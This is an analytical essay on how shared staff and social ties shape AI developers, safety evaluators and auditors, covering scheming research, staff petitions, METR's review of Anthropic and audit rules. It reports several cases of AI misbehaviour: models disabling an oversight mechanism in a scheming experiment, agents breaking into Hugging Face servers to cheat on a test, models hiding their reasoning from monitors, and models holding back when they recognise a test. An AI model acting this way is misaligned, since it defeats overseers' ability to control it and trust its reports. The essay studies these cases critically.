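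Hendrycks prefers a different approach to studying models, so he isn't a neutral judge. Shared enthusiasm is harmful only if it crowds out better ideas, and the essay doesn't show how much money or talent interpretability took from other work. Google DeepMind has many ties to the community, but it said in the week the essay appeared that it was pulling back from some of this work, so a company with such ties can evidently still change its mind.

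The most careful version of the criticism is in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute. It compares research on AI "scheming", the secret and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs. The ape researchers raised their animals almost like children, wanted them to succeed and relied heavily on impressive anecdotes, such as Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan.

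Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast. He recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including too few control conditions and too much reliance on striking examples. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", such as improving public transport, and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. Without a comparison group given milder instructions, it is hard to tell whether those models had goals of their own or were taking "at all costs" literally.

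Summerfield and colleagues add that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They ask for better evidence because they take the danger seriously. Their historical example also suggests that a field can correct itself without outsiders, since Terrace belonged to the group he refuted and a better method changed his mind.

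Some later evidence depends much less on interpretation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test, which was clear without having to read meaning into an ambiguous transcript. Whether this behavior was scheming is a separate question, because training that rewards high scores can teach a model to cheat without giving it any larger aim.

A narrow community may also define its subject narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, should count as safety research. They think many people in the field wrongly reserve the term for research on catastrophes.

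### Speed and candour

Close ties make job candidates easier to assess and speed up research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Forum discussions are quicker and often more detailed than peer review.

Friends can also tell each other things their employers would not let them publish. A former OpenAI employee described lawyers, policy staff and communications staff searching research papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher said that optimistic claims about AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If company reviewers filter published work this way, private conversations may give a more accurate picture of the risks than the papers.

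But this candour mostly benefits people already taking part in the discussion. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three common reasons for avoiding academic venues, one of which was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A researcher who feels this way may run a project efficiently but is unlikely to hear from anyone who thinks the project is a mistake.

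### What surveys leave out

There appears to be no published survey of a random sample of employees at the leading developers, though a good one would settle much about where they agree and disagree. The closest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers in general.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pew found its experts through conferences, and "private companies" could mean any firm, so the survey is weak evidence about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. It also can't show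 whether working at a company makes people more trusting or whether trusting people choose to work there.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

The only evidence of what company staff think is testimony. When he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that executives were more guarded in public than in private. But people who agree that AI "could" kill everyone may still disagree widely about how likely that is, since one might put the chance at 5% and another at 50%.

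Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, this might be because senior employees have better information, or because Anthropic's earliest recruits were unusually worried when they joined and have since been promoted.

### Joint action in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In response, the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and OpenAI's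 Sam Altman appeared to accuse Anthropic of abandoning democratic norms (Fortune, 2026).

Staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing both uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The letter had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February (WrittenlyHub, *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*), and nearly 900 in total by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, asking Google to adopt the same limits (The Decoder).

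Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. Hours later, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI asked to file a brief supporting its case (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading AI company would make the United States less competitive. Someone could agree with that without sharing any of Anthropic's views on safety, especially if their own company might be punished next.

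Most of the signatures on these letters came from Google, whose staff have their own history of protest, which suggests that the letters were not the work of one tight-knit community. Employees also don't need a background in AI safety to object to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Thousands of Google staff opposed a Pentagon drone-imaging project in 2018. In April 2026, more than 560 asked the company to refuse all classified military work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Another letter in the dispute contained demands for Microsoft and Amazon as well as Google (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*).

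Contacts between the companies may still have made it easier to act together. The joint letter said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies through fear that one of them would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Testing whether contacts helped would require data beyond the signatures, such as whether signatories were more likely than their colleagues to have worked with someone at a rival company.

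Agreement among staff did not lead the companies to adopt a common position. OpenAI kept its deal, and by April Google was reportedly close to a deal that lacked the protections Anthropic had wanted.

### The July 2026 petition

A larger petition followed in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI progress, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,100 staff at nearly a dozen companies signed it within about a day, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

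Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the early signatures with the number of LinkedIn profiles at each company. Zvi Mowshowitz published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Employer | Signatures | LinkedIn profiles | Share signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

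LinkedIn profile counts are an unreliable denominator. In July, LinkedIn showed more Anthropic employees than the 5,300 the company reported in a filing two months later. If OpenAI had 5,000 staff, its share would be 7%, and most of the gap with Anthropic would disappear. The Google figure is even harder to interpret, because any Google employee who worked on AI might have signed, not only people at DeepMind.

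Many people never sign petitions, so a 10% signing rate doesn't mean that the other 90% disagreed. A signature is also weak evidence of someone's private opinion when their employer supports the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

Public lists of names can also exaggerate agreement. In an example from Zollman's review, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red but has heard three others say "red", so the sensible answer is "red". Everyone who follows should reason similarly, and their announcements add nothing to what the group knows. An employee who sees their chief scientist's name on a petition may likewise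 defer to it, and the next employee sees two names. Asking staff anonymously before publishing any names would have produced better evidence.

The signatures from Meta are more informative because Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the petition's approach. He argued on the same day that warnings of doom and centralised control were themselves more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed anyway. Zhao had joined from OpenAI the year before, so he may have brought his views with him, but he may also have formed them from the same recent news that everyone else had read.

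Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Perhaps its staff disagreed with the petition, were afraid to sign it or never received it.

The companies didn't agree on everything that summer. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic didn't sign an open letter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and published its own position three days later. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies were judging different models, so they may not have disagreed about how much risk to accept.

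### Similar fears at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described two main problems. They said that reinforcement learning can teach models to get high scores by evading safeguards, and that models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

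The sources agreed much less about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. They also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. If they had merely absorbed their community's opinions, they might have agreed on the solutions as well as the problems.

Two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the companies' staff, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The article is therefore good evidence that these fears exist at both companies, but poor evidence of how common they are.

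The simplest explanation for the similar fears is that both groups had seen similar things. Both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions outside their tests. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to change in June because of what they were seeing in internal tests (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*). That is one person's impression, but the timing is consistent with it. Concern among staff wasn't new, though, as Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, had reported significant worries at several companies more than two years earlier.

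Shared assumptions probably had more influence on which danger people organised around. The July petition was about automated AI research, a longstanding worry in the safety community, and didn't mention discrimination or lost jobs. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of security and control, so it doesn't explain that choice by itself. The rest of the agreement came from coordination, since more than 1,000 people signed the same three-paragraph text. John Schulman, who has worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

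### Proposals to limit the pace of development

The companies' leaders also made proposals. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, but that this didn't mean halting training. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for the industry. Companies would go beyond a limit only if they understood their models' behaviour well enough, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Eight days later, in a second part to his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

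Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ … pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity unless they showed that they had adequate safeguards.

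Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This last objection is serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning is also one of the two things that most worried the sources in the Axios report, so a badly chosen limit could lead companies to rely more on training that their own staff fear.

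Kaplan was a lead author on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that prediction error, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, falls in a regular way as models, datasets and computing power grow. Shared origins gave the two companies a common way to describe progress, but Kaplan still rejected perplexity as the basis for a limit. Each company might also prefer a measure that constrains its rival more, though there is no public evidence that this influenced either proposal.

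### How alike the companies' models are

If shared staff made companies think alike, their models might behave alike too, and models do often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes when they came from different companies.

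Some of this similarity comes from the questions, because many models will choose a wrong answer that looks plausible, just as many students do. More accurate models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer.

Open-ended tasks avoid that problem because they have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Across many such requests, answers from DeepSeek's V3 were about as similar to those from OpenAI's GPT-4o as to those from a model by Alibaba, which, like DeepSeek, is a Chinese company.

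DeepSeek recruits mostly from Chinese universities and has few known staff in common with OpenAI, so shared employees probably don't explain that result. Both companies train on much of the same internet text, use transformers and adjust their models to give answers that people rate highly. Some developers also train models on the output of their rivals' models, which can reproduce those models' tendencies even when the companies share no staff.

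Staff might have more influence on choices that training data don't settle, such as which requests a model refuses or what it does when its instructions conflict. But similar laws and customers could also lead companies to the same choices. To isolate the effect of staff, researchers would need to compare two companies that use the same data and methods but recruit from different places. No developer publishes enough about its training data to allow that comparison.

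## Evaluators and regulators drawn from the same pool, 2023–2026

If people at several companies share a mistaken assumption, someone outside those companies may notice it. Since 2023, non-profit evaluators and government institutes have tested the leading developers' models and reviewed their safety claims. They need people who understand how companies train large models, and most of those people learned it at the companies.

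### Why evaluators need insiders' knowledge

When a new model fails a test of whether it can break into a computer network, it may lack the skill, the evaluators may have given it poor tools, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Someone who has trained similar models has a better idea of how to tell these explanations apart, for example by giving the model a little extra training on similar tasks and testing it again.

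Few people can get experience training leading AI models outside the companies that develop them. By Transformer's estimate, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which is far beyond a university department's budget.

Evaluators may soon need more of this knowledge. In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine a model while its developer is still training it, along with the training data and the developer's response to any warning signs. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo worries that a tendency to scheme could appear midway through training and be hidden by the end, when most testing takes place. Apollo plans to do these assessments itself and charges for its work, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

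Some checks don't require an insider. An accountant can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, but would struggle to judge whether the tests were good.

### Who works for the evaluators and who pays them

| Organisation | People with ties to developers or the safety community | What it receives from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Founder Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI | Free use of models, but no cash |
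| Apollo Research | Chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus | Fees for its work |
| AVERI, an auditing institute founded in 2026 | Director Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | Free use of models, but no cash |
| UK AI Security Institute | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI (both in senior posts in 2025) | Access to models; the government pays its staff |
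| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI (head of safety in late 2025) | Access to models; the government pays its staff |

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about AI agents in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Transformer found that several METR researchers came from AI companies and others from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Former employees are not necessarily loyal to the companies they left. Tom Cunningham, an economist now on METR's staff, left OpenAI in 2025 after warning colleagues about the tension between analysis and advocacy.

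METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from the leading developers' employees. Its stated rule doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares. The UK institute funds and partners with METR, so agreement between the two about a model is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

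*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the blogger SE Gyges (2026), is the harshest criticism of these arrangements. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also points out that free access to a model is worth a lot of money, since the companies sell that access.

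Gyges's argument about donors is weaker. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and METR received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient financed. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always intended the money for METR but admits having no proof. Coefficient also funds Transformer, so its money doesn't always prevent criticism of these ties.

Apollo Research charges for its evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says Apollo generally asks for market rates. Apollo refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and any employee with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. Under these rules, a client who dislikes one report can still hire someone else for the next. AVERI, like METR, refuses cash. Brundage has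 suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

Public funding reduces dependence on clients, but officials can still have private interests. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce that preceded the UK institute, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build large models. Personal ties are harder to give up than investments. Christiano, for example, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving when Transformer described his role at CAISI.

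### Four threats to independence

An evaluator might go easy on a company because of money, the hope of a future job, friendship or shared assumptions. The usual remedies are disclosure, recusal from particular cases, and a waiting period before someone can move between evaluator and company.

| Threat | Disclosure | Recusal | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Helps readers allow for it | Works for one person's shares, but not for the organisation's income | Does little, since people can keep their shares |
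| Future job | Covers job talks, but not hopes | Works once talks begin | Helps most |
| Friendship | Helps somewhat | Works if few staff have friends at the company | Does little |
| Shared assumptions | Does little, since people may not notice them | Does little if colleagues share them | Does little |

A waiting period is difficult to enforce in California, where METR has its headquarters. If METR's contracts barred employees from joining Anthropic for a year after an evaluation, the clause would probably be void, like other non-competes there. A promise by Anthropic not to hire METR's staff could resemble the agreements that the US government challenged in 2010.

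US audit law avoids this problem by restricting the auditing firm instead of the worker. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI would have to cover researchers as well as executives, because developers most want to hire researchers. It would also disrupt evaluations while there are so few evaluators. If one METR researcher joined Anthropic, the rule could bar the most experienced outside team from evaluating the company for a year.

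Shared assumptions need a different remedy, such as including people who trained elsewhere, though this isn't always necessary. *Lessons from a Chimp*, for example, which criticised research on scheming, came from the UK institute, and its lead author, Christopher Summerfield, had worked at DeepMind.

### What patent examiners did for future employers

AI evaluation is too new for a good study of whether evaluators favour companies they might later join, but patent examination is much older. The US Patent and Trademark Office decides which inventions deserve patents, and many of its examiners later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann linked examiners' decisions to their later employers.

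Examiners may often approve their future employer's applications simply because that firm writes good ones, so their approval rates need to be compared with their colleagues'. In a hypothetical case, an examiner grants 72% of applications from the firm that later hires her and 60% of those from other firms. Her colleagues grant 65% of that firm's applications and 60% of the others. Her gap is 12 percentage points and theirs is 5, so about 7 points need an explanation other than the quality of the firm's work.

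Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Later patents also tended to cite these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. Because examiners were already lenient towards firms that never hired them, recusal after a job offer would come too late to prevent most of the problem.

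Some evidence from banking points the other way. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them moved to private employers when enforcement was strict. This is hard to explain if banks mainly reward leniency. Strict rules may instead make banks willing to pay more for people who understand those rules.

AI evaluators could face either incentive. A researcher who finds a flaw that a company missed has shown excellent skill, but one with a reputation for embarrassing employers may get fewer offers. There are only a few leading developers, so offending one closes off more of the job market than offending one law firm would. Nobody could yet repeat the patent study for AI, because evaluators produce a few long reports a year instead of thousands of comparable decisions.

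### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic provides a more direct test, though only in one case. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They put in as much time as about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

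METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, scores had been rising 1.4 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

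METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

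Since 1.97 is less than 2, Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true and still misled readers. Even an independent outsider could not have made this criticism without access to the private report, so access mattered at least as much as independence in this case.

METR had also criticised Anthropic in a May review of the company's February risk report. The report didn't adequately support its conclusion, METR (2026) wrote, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. Anthropic still gave METR much more access that summer, which is evidence against Gyges's claim that METR must "play nice" or lose its place at the company.

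But the November finding may not have hurt Anthropic much. Dario Amodei had already said in September that AI progress was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving faster. Finding a problem that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

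The evidence on shared assumptions is mixed. The safety community had long worried that AI would speed up AI research, so METR's conclusion was one its members might expect to reach. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration yet. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The data therefore seem to have changed some minds, although the community's concerns may still have influenced which question METR chose to study.

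Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but defended the decision. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he thought the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. Uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints, in German, a passage in which METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

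Redactions make an evaluator's independence more important. Readers who cannot see all the data cannot decide for themselves whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better estimate, so they have to trust that METR weighed the evidence fairly and did not let friendships influence its judgment.

One report can't show whether METR softened any of its criticism, whether an evaluator with fewer ties would have been harsher, or how other developers would behave. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, but not xAI. A better test would give the same private data to a second team, perhaps economists who study productivity in other industries, and compare the two teams' conclusions before either had read the other's.

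In October Anthropic began a separate and closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

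Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. That addresses one financial conflict of interest, but sharing an office every day could make friendships more likely. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike bank examiners, whom a bank can't send home, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Its six people work at a company with more than 5,000 employees.

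### Who will carry out the Illinois audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The audits will check compliance with the law and the company's own published rules. Accounting and security firms could do much of this work, but someone still has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough to find the dangers they were meant to find.

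That might take roughly 26 specialists. METR's November assessment needed about 28 person-weeks to answer one difficult question at one company. If each audit included six such questions and the law covered seven developers, the audits would need about 1,160 person-weeks a year, with each specialist working 44 weeks. METR's website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders, and they already have other work. The number of questions is a guess, and a simple compliance check would need far fewer specialists.

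Former employees of the developers are the most obvious additional source of auditors, but a waiting period would rule out many of them. If auditors had to spend two years away from every developer first, anyone who left after 1 January 2026 would be ineligible on the day the requirement begins. Those who left earlier would have no inside experience of newer training methods. A rule that barred people only from auditing their own former employer would leave more candidates, since someone from OpenAI could audit Google, but it would not address assumptions the two companies share.

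The people writing the standards for these audits come from much the same pool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework, has 48 authors, whose employers included AVERI, METR, Apollo, GovAI and SaferAI. AVERI also endorsed the Illinois bill, which could create work for it. Most professions write their own standards, and few other people could have written these. The authors did include someone from UL Solutions, which has long certified ordinary products.

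Better technology could let companies accept auditors whom they wouldn't trust with their secrets. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models inside a secure computing system. Google couldn't see the test questions, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. MINT Research reports that the security added less than 5% to the computing cost, but that the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work. Google's own services still verified part of the system, and AVERI gave its results only to Google.

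This method could open testing to university researchers and product-safety firms. It would help less with questions about how a company trained its model, which still require access to people and records. A mixed team might be best for those questions. A former employee of an AI developer could spot what is missing from the records, and colleagues from other industries could question what the former employee takes for granted. The state could keep a list of qualified teams and assign one to each developer, so that companies would pay for their audits without choosing the auditors.
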